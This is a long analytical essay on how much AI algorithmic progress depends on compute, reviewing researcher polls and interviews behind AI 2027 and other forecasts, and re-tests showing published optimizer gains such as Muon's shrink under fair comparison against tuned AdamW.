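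Many of the forecasts that safety researchers encountered early on started from compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted when human-level AI would arrive from the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, which he later changed to 2040, and in about 2000 Kurzweil and Legg predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median of 2050. Readers who changed careers because of these forecasts had already accepted that compute was a good guide to progress. They are therefore an unrepresentative sample, but they may still be right, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers the track record of such forecasts surprisingly good.

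Wanting to limit compute is a more obvious source of motivated reasoning, since a cap on chips is more attractive if it would also slow algorithmic progress. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would propose a moratorium on new data centres, people on a forum popular with safety researchers argued about how much it would slow AI. One thought progress might fall to a quarter of its speed, because about half of algorithmic progress depended on growth in hardware. Another agreed that data centres mattered but said people were "wishful-thinking about how much time it buys". Another guess was that even ending chip production worldwide would stretch timelines only 1.3- to 3-fold. These people mostly seemed to want AI to slow down, but they still disagreed about how much limiting compute would slow it.

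The belief that AI could soon improve itself through software alone has the strongest effect in the opposite direction. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI systems that improve AI software would set off accelerating progress or whether new ideas would become too hard to find. It compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and finds that software efficiency has probably grown faster.

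Measuring research effort by the number of researchers alone can make a software-driven takeoff look more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency doubled four times while the number of researchers doubled twice. Each doubling of effort then brought two doublings of efficiency, and the loop accelerates if each brings more than one. Now suppose that experiment compute doubled eight times in the same period, and that labour and compute each have an exponent of 0.5. Effort then doubled five times, and each doubling brought only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, too few for the loop to accelerate.

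*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite simplification by treating experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI systems' time horizon, the length of task they can complete. The numbers of researchers and chips have both multiplied over the past decade, so the historical record fits either assumption reasonably well. Modellers have to choose between them on other grounds, which leaves room for prior expectations. Forethought also published the interviews in which researchers named experiments as a constraint, so it did not ignore the other side.

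The AI Futures team's first timelines model, published in April 2025, is a small example of such an omission. It counted only labour as an input to better software. Its successor in December added experiment compute, which moved the forecast for automated coding back by about a year. Calling the omission a bias would overstate it, because the team's *Takeoff Forecast*, published alongside the first model, did allow for experiment compute.

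### A dispute over what safety researchers assume

One well-informed commenter thought safety researchers gave compute too much credit for progress. He was responding to the statistical study of image-recognition models, which found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much as additional compute and data. He thought algorithms contributed much more on harder tasks, but alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) still seemed to him to assume that compute drove most progress. He said he had cited the study within the past year, and he predicted that the typical person in the field would later wish they had changed their mind sooner.

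His main example was a pause on very large training runs, which would stop the growth of training compute. But he argued that it would barely slow the search for algorithms, because researchers mostly search with many small runs. He thought a permanent cap at the current size would, at best, double the time until advanced AI arrived.

The first reply, a scathing one, argued that the study's division of credit could help with forecasting but could not show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. The compute used in a single training run was therefore only a lower bound on the compute that the progress had required. The reply called "algorithmic" progress "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". It pointed out that some of the ideas behind ResNets, a very successful image-recognition design, dated from 1989, when nobody had the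 computers to exploit them.

The original commenter replied that he had never claimed people could find algorithms without experiments. He was talking about a cap on large runs, while chips kept getting cheaper and small experiments continued as before.

A milder reply was that nobody had a clear picture of how algorithmic improvement happens, but that large experiments probably play some part, so a pause might lose more time than he expected. He answered that people could look at how researchers had actually worked. Those who designed more efficient transformers, or worked out how to balance a model's size against its training data, had mostly run small experiments and extrapolated the curves. They generally knew how an idea would turn out before anybody tried it in a large run. The other side accepted this up to a point but wanted a more systematic analysis, and recalled that some techniques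 for storing a model's numbers less precisely seemed to work much better above a certain scale. Also, even an experiment that is small compared with the largest training run may use a huge amount of compute by earlier standards.

Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides imagined different policies. Someone can accept, as the original commenter did, that finding algorithms takes a lot of experiment compute, and still expect a cap on large runs to leave the search mostly intact. The remaining dispute is about whether small trials predict large results. Paino's remark that many innovations disappoint at scale counts against the commenter's confidence that they do. The commenter's evidence also consisted of successes, and researchers may never have written up small experiments that misled them about large models.

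The exchange is weak evidence about safety researchers. It contains one insider's impression that his colleagues overrate compute, and replies from others who thought he underrated it. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with experts in the field, safety researchers disagree on important questions more than outsiders may realise, and the role of compute could well be one of those questions. If so, applying the same correction to all safety researchers would make some of their estimates better and others worse.

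### Inside and outside the laboratories

It may be more useful to divide researchers by whether they work at a leading company than by whether they work on safety. According to Transformer, safety-minded researchers have worked inside the laboratories since the early 2010s, when some joined organisations such as DeepMind. A safety researcher at such a company can share a cluster with capabilities teams and hear about methods that the company never publishes. She also depends on the company's ability to raise money for chips. Her circumstances, and therefore her likely errors, may resemble those of a capabilities researcher at the same company more than those of a safety researcher at a small charity.

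People outside AI companies could misjudge the role of compute in either direction because they see only part of the research. They can read about large chip orders but usually cannot see unpublished algorithms, which would lead them to overestimate compute's role. They would underestimate it if they read about a method without seeing the thousands of trial runs behind it. Anyone who works mainly with other people's finished models may also need few chips for experiments and assume that the same is true elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected something like this when they lowered the figure from their six safety researchers. Those six gave answers that implied a fairly weak dependence on compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers always exaggerate it.

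### How much the argument can support

We can't infer the size of an error from the motive for it. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5. Forecasters can ignore pride if it lowers researchers' answers by 0.01, but not if it lowers them by 0.2. The evidence about couples and co-authors doesn't help us choose between these numbers. Counting the motives on each side doesn't help either, because one strong motive can outweigh four weak ones. The effects of pride and the queue for chips might even cancel out, leaving researchers' answers correct. A forecaster who corrected for pride alone would then introduce an error.

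The argument is also too flexible, because a critic can use it to dismiss both low and high estimates. The critic can attribute a researcher's elasticity estimate of 0.2 to pride in her own ideas, or an estimate of 0.6 to having to queue for chips. If a safety researcher gives the same estimates, the critic can attribute the low one to never having worked at the frontier and the high one to wanting a reason to regulate data centres.

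People have also suspected bias in AI forecasts. In a debate about a well-known forecast that put transformative AI in the 2050s, one commenter suspected that social pressure had kept the date from being earlier. Another had previously suspected that people's forecasts were too early because they hoped to live to see transformative AI. The first commenter admitted that his own hypothesis was worryingly hard to falsify.

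Proponents of the bias argument could avoid this by making predictions before anyone knows the answers. If pride affects researchers' judgment, people who invented a method should give compute less credit for its success than the engineers who ran the cluster do. If memory affects it, researchers should give compute more credit after listing the trial runs behind their last result, just as the students gave their supervisors more. If queuing for compute affects it, researchers' estimates of compute's importance should rise when chips are short and fall when a new data centre opens. A survey could test all three predictions quite cheaply.

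No published study appears to have asked capabilities and safety researchers the same questions about compute and compared their answers with a measurement. A good study would recruit both kinds of researcher from inside and outside the leading companies. Everyone would consider the same imaginary laboratory, with the same staff and projects, and estimate how much its algorithmic progress would slow if it lost 90% of its experiment compute. This would keep respondents from answering about their own projects, which may be unusual. A random half of each of the four groups would first list the experiments behind a recent result, to test whether thinking about those experiments changes their estimates.

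Six respondents would be far too few. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the elasticity, a survey needs about 64 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups. Even a clear difference would not show which group was closer to the truth. To test that, participants should also predict measurable results, such as the compute-equivalent gain of ten new training methods in a small model and in one that uses 1,000 times more compute. The organisers would then train the models and score the predictions.

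That would test judgements about which improvements need scale. To test judgements about the search for improvements itself, a company would have to record its researchers' predictions before reallocating chips between teams, then track how much each team found. The reallocation would have to be random, or nearly so, because companies usually have a reason for taking chips away from a team, and it may be that the team was running out of ideas.

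## What researchers say when asked: surveys and interviews

Without a study like that, forecasters have polled small groups of researchers, often people they knew, and academics have put broader questions to hundreds of others. Most respondents thought compute mattered, but their answers differ enough to change a forecast. They differ partly because the respondents do different work and partly because they were asked different questions.

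### The polls behind AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on two polls, which they describe as informal and unscientific. Respondents were asked how much faster their "overall research progress" would be with ten times as much compute, and how much slower with a tenth as much.

On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about having more compute. About 26% expected to work less than 20% faster, and 37% expected to more than double their speed. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, which corresponds to a compute elasticity between 0.08 and 0.30.

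The AI-safety researchers, who answered on Slack, were asked about having both more and less compute. With ten times as much, they expected to be 1.18 times as fast (the median), an elasticity of only 0.07. With a tenth as much, they expected to be 60% as fast, which is the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland started from and implies an elasticity of 0.22. Their answers therefore imply an elasticity three times as high for losing compute as for gaining it.

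Both answers could be right. A researcher plans her projects around the chips she has. If she loses nine tenths of them, most of those projects no longer fit, but if she suddenly gets ten times as many, she may have nothing ready to run on them. The difference matters for policy because a government could take chips away from companies or only stop them from buying more. A freeze on purchases withholds compute that researchers would otherwise have gained, so the answers about extra compute seem more relevant to it. But those answers probably understate the loss, since researchers who expected their compute to grow over several years would have planned for it.

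The individual answers about a cut varied widely. One person expected to work at 20% of the usual speed, and another at a little under half. Two gave ranges, 50–90% and 75–90%. A fifth expected full speed for theoretical research and half speed for experimental research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland counted as two data points, so the six data points seem to come from five people. Without the fifth person's answer about theory, the median drops from 60% to 50% and the elasticity rises from 0.22 to 0.30. Even if these five had been a random sample of safety researchers, a 94% confidence interval for the median would run from the lowest answer to the highest.

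Kokotajlo and Lifland say they were speculating when they reduced the 60% to 40%. Their 22% for a thirtyfold cut seems to be an arithmetical slip, not an allowance for extra damage from deep cuts. A footnote derives it from the formula 0.4^(log 30/log 10), which assumes a fixed elasticity and comes to 0.26. With the correct figure, researchers who worked 30 times faster would make progress nearly 8 times faster, not 7.

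The slip may have spread to another estimate. A safety researcher worked backwards from the AI 2027 numbers and got an elasticity of about 0.43, which is what a thirtyfold speed-up and a sevenfold gain imply. Without the slip, the answer would be 0.40. The difference is small, but it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion about compute.

The team's later model also uses about 0.40. One team member explained that it treats ten times as much experiment compute as giving about 2.5 times as much research effort. This is the same as the earlier adjustment, since 2.5 is 1 divided by 0.4, but the same team chose both, so the match is not independent confirmation. The team member said that interviews and surveys informed the number, but it is a modelling choice, not a poll result. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the others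 are intuitive guesses.

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland also polled eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. At an elasticity of 0.4, a company would need about 100 times as much experiment compute to get the same gain. People hired for their talent have a reason to value it highly, but the companies' very high salaries suggest that their managers value it highly too.

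### Interviews with researchers from the leading companies

In March 2024, interviewers spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies for a report that Forethought published a year later. They asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The company's compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The interviewers asked how long the company would then take to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years.

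The researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, far less than 900. One expected three years of progress to take two years, another expected it to take less than four months, and the most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would fit into three. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra labour would not speed things up enormously.

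These answers imply a stronger dependence on compute than the Slack poll does. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average at about 5 times the current pace, then doubled it to 10 for software alone because they think about half of current progress comes from training compute. They also estimate that having 30 times as many workers would speed up research 3 times. Dividing 10 by 3 leaves a gain of 3.3 from thinking 30 times faster, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.65. Their range for the benefit of extra workers, 1.5 to 6 times, gives elasticities from 0.44 to 0.85.

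| Who answered | What they imagined | Typical answer | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | Ten times as much compute for their own research | 1.2 to 2 times as fast | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Safety researchers on Slack | Ten times as much compute for their own research | 1.18 times as fast | 0.07 |
| Safety researchers on Slack | A tenth as much compute for their own research | 60% of usual speed | 0.22 |
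| The two AI 2027 forecasters | A tenth as much compute for frontier researchers | 40% of usual speed | 0.40 |
| The team behind the later model | Ten times as much experiment compute | 2.5 times the research effort | 0.40 |
| Five researchers from leading companies | 900 times as much labour | About 5 times the overall pace | Roughly 0.65 |

The interviews also cast doubt on the surprisingly close agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland's two estimates for fully automated research, 26 from the Slack poll and 24 from the interviews. Both calculations include a step at which the company has 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast. At that step, the poll-based calculation gives 21 and the interview-based one gives 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduced only the poll-based estimate, to allow for AI researchers being too similar to one another. Without that reduction, it would have been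 about twice the interview-based estimate.

Five people is still a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. One, from a leading AI company, was glad to hear that others also expected compute to be a bottleneck, because they found the idea of software improving itself without that limit terrifying. This is a small sign of wishful thinking, which people usually suspect in safety researchers.

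Epoch AI published interviews with AI experts in August 2024. According to Forethought, they covered the tasks that make up AI research, how to test AI systems on those tasks, and when AI might automate the work. Such answers help forecasters estimate when research labour will become abundant, but not how much that labour could achieve without more chips.

### What hundreds of researchers answered

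Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Resource Democratization* (2024). In spring and summer 2022 they contacted people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences while at US institutions, and people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities and 29% in industry.

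*The Main Resource is the Human* reports the results of a survey of researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The survey asked each researcher about the project that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their project's budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute.

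Respondents answered questions about the whole field differently. Gelles and colleagues asked them whether each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade and whether it would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agree for the past decade | Strongly agree for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
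| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

When the researchers looked back, more of them strongly credited compute than any other factor, and algorithms came last. This counts against the view that pride makes researchers give ideas too much credit. Algorithms came first only when they looked ahead, which could reflect optimism about their own profession or a sensible guess that compute would become too expensive to keep growing as fast.

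A respondent could strongly agree about all five factors, so the percentages are also not shares of credit. They don't measure what people thought about the search for algorithms.

The survey also asked whether a lack of resources had changed people's plans. In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Researchers may avoid the problem by choosing topics that need less compute. One respondent would have liked more compute but deliberately picked projects that didn't need it, and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Such a researcher can truthfully answer that compute hardly limits their work, even though it determined what they work on.

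Researchers who already used a lot of compute worried more about not having enough in future. They were also more likely to have changed plans because they lacked compute, and to agree that compute had driven progress. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive research may choose it and then come to depend on compute. Working with large systems may also teach researchers things that others don't get to see. In either case, the average opinion across the field would be a poor guide to what people at the frontier think.

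The survey contains few such people. Its top category started at 500,000 GPU-hours for the respondent's largest project, and so few respondents chose it that it was merged with the category below for analysis. If a GPU does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 500,000 hours is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the compute used in the largest training runs today.

CSET concluded that policymakers cannot use compute as an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress. That seems right for the several hundred researchers it surveyed, whose work varied, but it doesn't follow that the few companies at the frontier could manage with much less compute.

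Two other surveys asked about hypothetical changes in compute. According to Gelles and colleagues, most respondents to a 2019 expert survey expected unlimited compute to speed up progress by at least 50%. The survey had no comparable question about data or talent, so it doesn't show how compute ranks against them. The result also can't be converted into an elasticity, because that requires a finite increase in compute.

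In 2022, AI Impacts, a group that surveys machine-learning researchers about the future of AI, asked how different AI's capabilities would now be if fewer researchers or less data, compute, funding or algorithmic progress had been available in the past. Because the question covers many years, respondents don't have to imagine suddenly losing most of their chips. But it lists algorithms and compute separately, even though progress in algorithms may depend on compute. A respondent who imagines less compute has to decide whether the field would still have found the same algorithms. Assuming it would leaves out the effect of compute on algorithmic progress, which forecasters need to know, while the opposite assumption combines that effect with the effect of smaller training runs. A follow-up question about how many of today's methods researchers would have found by now with less compute could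 separate the two effects.

No survey from 2026 appears to have asked researchers at the leading companies how a cut in compute would affect their work. Forecasters therefore still rely on answers from 2024 and early 2025, when AI systems did much less of the research.

### Whose work the answers describe

Eli Lifland and his colleagues asked a few researchers from frontier companies how much AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress. Five answers ranged from just over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2. A critic who thought the true figure was closer to 2 offered to pass the questions on to more people. In 2025, before any new answers came in, Lifland predicted that respondents outside the frontier laboratories would generally report larger speed-ups, mainly because their work needs less compute, but also because some of them start projects from scratch or do work that takes less expertise,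 where AI helps more. He said the frontier researchers' answers should get by far the most weight.

Suppose a university researcher spends four days of a five-day project writing code and one waiting for experiments, while a frontier researcher spends two days writing code and three waiting. An AI tool that doubles the speed of writing code cuts the university project to three days and the frontier project to four. The university researcher would correctly report a speed-up of 1.67, and the frontier researcher a speed-up of 1.25.

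The same two people would also disagree about the effect of a chip shortage. If each experiment took twice as long, the university project would take six days and the frontier project eight. So a survey with too many people who need little compute will overestimate how much AI labour helps and underestimate how much a chip shortage hurts. The safety researchers on Slack may be such a sample.

Even if Lifland's prediction came true, it wouldn't show who was misjudging the speed-ups. Outsiders might report larger speed-ups because they get larger ones or because they are worse at estimating them. To tell these apart, a survey would need to record how much of their time respondents spend waiting for experiments and compare people whose work is similar.

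METR (2025) ran a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. The experts thought this more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. The two groups may disagree partly about compute, since replacing researchers speeds up progress only as far as experiments and other constraints allow.

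### How the wording changes the answer

Answers to the Slack poll depended on whether people imagined gaining compute or losing it. The speed of the change probably matters too. A researcher who loses most of her chips today has to abandon experiments already running. If compute merely grows more slowly for ten years, she has time to find ways of working that need less of it, but the gap in compute eventually becomes much larger than in any of the polls. If experiment compute doubled each year instead of tripling, a company would have about 58 times less after ten years. At an elasticity of 0.22, this would divide research effort by 2.4, and at 0.4, by 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland were comfortable extrapolating from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, but thought a hundredfold cut was too far.

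Researchers know their own projects best, so they can probably give better-informed answers about their own work than about the whole field. But adding up those answers would miss a shared loss, because if everyone's compute were cut, researchers would also have fewer new models and results to borrow from each other.

The answers also depend on which compute the question covers. The Slack question referred only to the compute that respondents had access to, which some might take to include large training runs or the chips that run AI assistants. Forethought's interviewers told people that the AI workers would have their own compute, so the answers were mostly about the chips left for research. This distinction matters more as AI does more of the work. The safety researcher who got 0.43 from the AI 2027 numbers guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor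 of about 2 with human researchers, but about 3.5 if AI did all the research, because the company would also lose AI workers. The implied elasticity rises from 0.43 to 0.78, though his view of the value of experiments hardly changes.

Even the same person may give inconsistent answers. The five interviewees also estimated the separate gains from avoiding bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scale and allocating resources better. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, these gains multiply to an average of about 14, compared with 5 for the overall speed-up. One interviewee's separate gains multiply to at least 400, although he put the overall speed-up at 20. Another's multiply to about 1.5, although that person expected an overall speed-up of at least 3. Multiplying the gains is crude, because they overlap and some apply only to experiments, but asking for both kinds of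 estimate exposed the inconsistency.

Large samples don't remove such effects. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey fixed the year and asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by then, or fixed the probability and asked for the year.

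### What testimony can show

The software developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI tools had helped them with work they had just done. A question about working with a tenth of the usual compute should be harder to answer accurately, because few people have tried it. The tools have improved since the trial, so the size of the developers' error is a poor guide to errors today, but the fact that they were wrong is a good reason not to treat confident self-reports as measurements.

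The median answer from researchers surveyed by Lifland's team was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.2. The AI 2027 website put the figure for December 2024 at 1.05. Lifland thought the forecasters had mostly arrived at that number independently of the survey, and he gave several reasons why it could be lower. The website measured the speed-up from a later starting point, and he thought at least two respondents had confused faster work with faster progress.

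His critic asked whether any question would need no correction, or would at least let the team set the correction in advance. Lifland replied that he would adjust less if respondents explained their reasoning and showed that they had understood the difference. This would be an improvement because the team could identify respondents who had misread the question, though not those who had understood it and were still wrong.

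The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, but we can't tell whether those beliefs are biased without an outside measurement. The researcher on Slack who expected to work at 20% speed and the one who expected 75–90% may both have been right about their own projects. Testing their estimates would require taking away nine tenths of their chips and measuring how much their work slowed.

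## Whether published improvements hold up when others test them

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but researchers' judgements of their own methods are easier to check. People who publish a new training method usually state how much it helps, and anyone with enough chips can test that claim by training models with it. A fair re-test gives the old and new methods the same compute and the same amount of tuning, which is the search for good hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training starts). If published gains regularly shrink in fair re-tests, researchers have been giving their own methods too much credit, at least in their papers.

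### Eleven optimizers on equal terms

An optimizer is the rule that determines how a model's parameters change after each batch of training data. Most language model developers have long used AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) listed the speed-ups over AdamW claimed by the inventors of ten alternatives. Eight claimed a twofold speed-up, one claimed 1.4-fold and one threefold.

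The Stanford University team then tested AdamW against ten rivals, several of them from that list. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The training text ranged from about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently, to eight times that.

The team spent most of its effort on tuning. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the change if the loss fell noticeably, and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best values from a formula fitted to the 12 earlier cases.

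To turn losses into speed-ups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as its training data grew and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each of the other optimizers. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach the loss another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, that optimizer's speed-up is 1.3. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this speed-up is close to a compute-equivalent gain.

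The best rivals to AdamW, among them Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. Their advantage over AdamW fell from at most 1.4-fold in the smallest model to about 1.1-fold in the largest. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.4-fold gain is about half of a claimed doubling, and a 1.1-fold gain is about a seventh. In the largest model with the most data, the advantage had no visible effect on ten standard tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. Extending the fitted curves to 7 billion parameters puts Muon slightly behind AdamW, though that is a long way to extrapolate.

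### Does the gain really shrink with size?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that other teams had tuned their larger models badly. They worked out how the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero) should change as a model grows. They tuned each optimizer carefully at 190 million parameters, then applied these rules to larger models. Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, kept a gain of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when they left the hyperparameters unchanged as the models grew.

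This doesn't quite refute the Stanford result, because Wen, Hall and colleagues had also adjusted their hyperparameters for size. But at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their formula against a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have been at a disadvantage there. In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again found that ordinary Muon gained only about 10% at that size. A version that held the overall magnitude of each weight matrix fixed gained 20–30%. It also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the team had picked the hyperparameters for both runs by hand. They were now testing their own invention, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

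The result also depends on what the re-test holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues trained small models with Muon and AdamW. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal time on the same chip, it still won on images but lost on language, because Muon's own calculations took up 56–70% of training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW's. Better software would reduce this overhead, which also matters less in large language models. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar conflict between equal-data and equal-time results in much larger diffusion models.

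| Re-test | Largest model | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | Gain shrank to about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Gain stayed near 1.4 with the right scaling rules |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues | 1.2 billion in the tuned comparison | About 1.1, or 1.2 to 1.3 for the modified version |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 34 million | Better for equal data, worse on language for equal time |
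| *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* | 15 billion | Lower loss per step, but slower to reach intermediate losses |

None of these re-tests of Muon found the twofold gain in language-model training that its advocates claimed. It is still unclear whether the real gain shrinks as models get larger.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public benchmark in which 13 entries had to train nine different kinds of model on the same hardware, each with a single set of hyperparameters. A variant of AdamW came first. The runner-up was nominally a newer optimizer, but its settings made it practically identical to a very well-tuned AdamW. Muon came sixth, though it would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier.

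### An old pattern

Earlier re-tests in other parts of machine learning found much the same. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis et al., 2017) found that standard LSTMs beat newer designs for language once they were properly tuned. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) re-tested methods that teach a network to place similar items close together. It found that the newest methods were at best marginally better than the classic ones, although papers had reported dramatic progress. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer and found that most brought no improvement in its set-up.

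*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters. Six seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. After the team corrected for the number of tests, only two of the six improvements remained convincing. Models with one of those two changes failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

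### How a gain gets inflated

**Weak baselines.** Many optimizer papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a much larger language model. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast in a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors, who had tuned their baseline separately, claimed only a 1.4-fold speedup, which was the claim closest to the measured gain.

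Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. A researcher who tunes the old method poorly enough to leave its loss 2% above its best can therefore report a compute gain of about 1.4 times, even if the new method is no better.

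A new method can appear better than its baseline because it was tuned more. Even when both methods share the same hyperparameters, the comparison may be unfair, because the shared values may suit only one of them. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a proposal to weaken Muon's weight decay as training goes on. The new version had a gain of 1.52 with shared hyperparameters, but only 1.03 after Xin tuned both versions.

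Zhao and colleagues trained every modification with the learning rate and other optimizer settings they used for their baseline. Some modifications that failed might have worked with their own settings, so the study may understate the benefits of new ideas, which the original papers probably overstated.

A test at one small scale can mislead when gains depend on scale. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one combination of changes was indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters but performed best at 3 billion. The small advantage Xin found after tuning grew by about 40% as the number of parameters active for each token rose eightfold, to 15 million. That trend comes from three tiny models, two of which were run only once per setting.

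Even the number of chips a team owns can affect which method wins. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think those two won largely because they do well with small batches, which Semenov's team used in its most extensive tests. Small batches suit a machine with a few chips.

**Selective publication.** When Zhao and colleagues trained the same baseline three times with different random numbers, its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. If 19 teams each tried a useless modification once, the luckiest would see an improvement of nearly 0.4 points on average. That is not far below the four apparent improvements that failed the stricter test, which were between 0.45 and 0.53 points. If only the lucky team published, the literature would contain a false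 gain even though no one misreported their results. The re-tests did not measure how many failed ideas go unpublished.

### Do researchers believe the inflated numbers?

Some researchers apparently believe the published gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long survey, repeats the claim that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW and calls this a qualitative shift. An inventor who copied a weak baseline in good faith presumably believes the result too. Others may know that their comparison favored their own method and expect readers to discount it. None of the researchers who ran these re-tests asked the inventors what gain they privately expected.

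Developers' behaviour suggests that they did discount such claims. Wen, Hall and colleagues report that initial training accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a large language model. A company that believed it could halve that cost by changing its optimizer would have had a strong reason to switch, yet in 2025 the researchers found only one notable exception to the use of AdamW, Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. Caution about a failed training run may explain some of the reluctance, but probably not all of it. Narang and colleagues had been similarly puzzled that the most widely used transformers contained few of the many published modifications.

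Several developers have since adopted Muon, including DeepSeek for its V4 model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. They didn't need to believe in a twofold gain, because even a 1.1-fold gain would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $91 million.

Large developers also have their own ways of catching false gains. In its technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes using experiments to improve its designs step by step. According to Xin, the company compares methods on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size, and tunes the hyperparameters jointly. Researchers who regularly see promising ideas fail on such a ladder are less likely to stay overconfident. Forecasters most want answers from these researchers, so a correction for overconfidence based on academic papers could easily be too large.

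Even if most small improvements are illusory, researchers could still be right about progress as a whole. One tenfold improvement is worth about as much as 24 improvements of 10% each, compounded. A researcher who overrates dozens of optimizers but correctly judges the transformer may have a fairly accurate idea of how much algorithms have contributed.

### Where the missing credit goes

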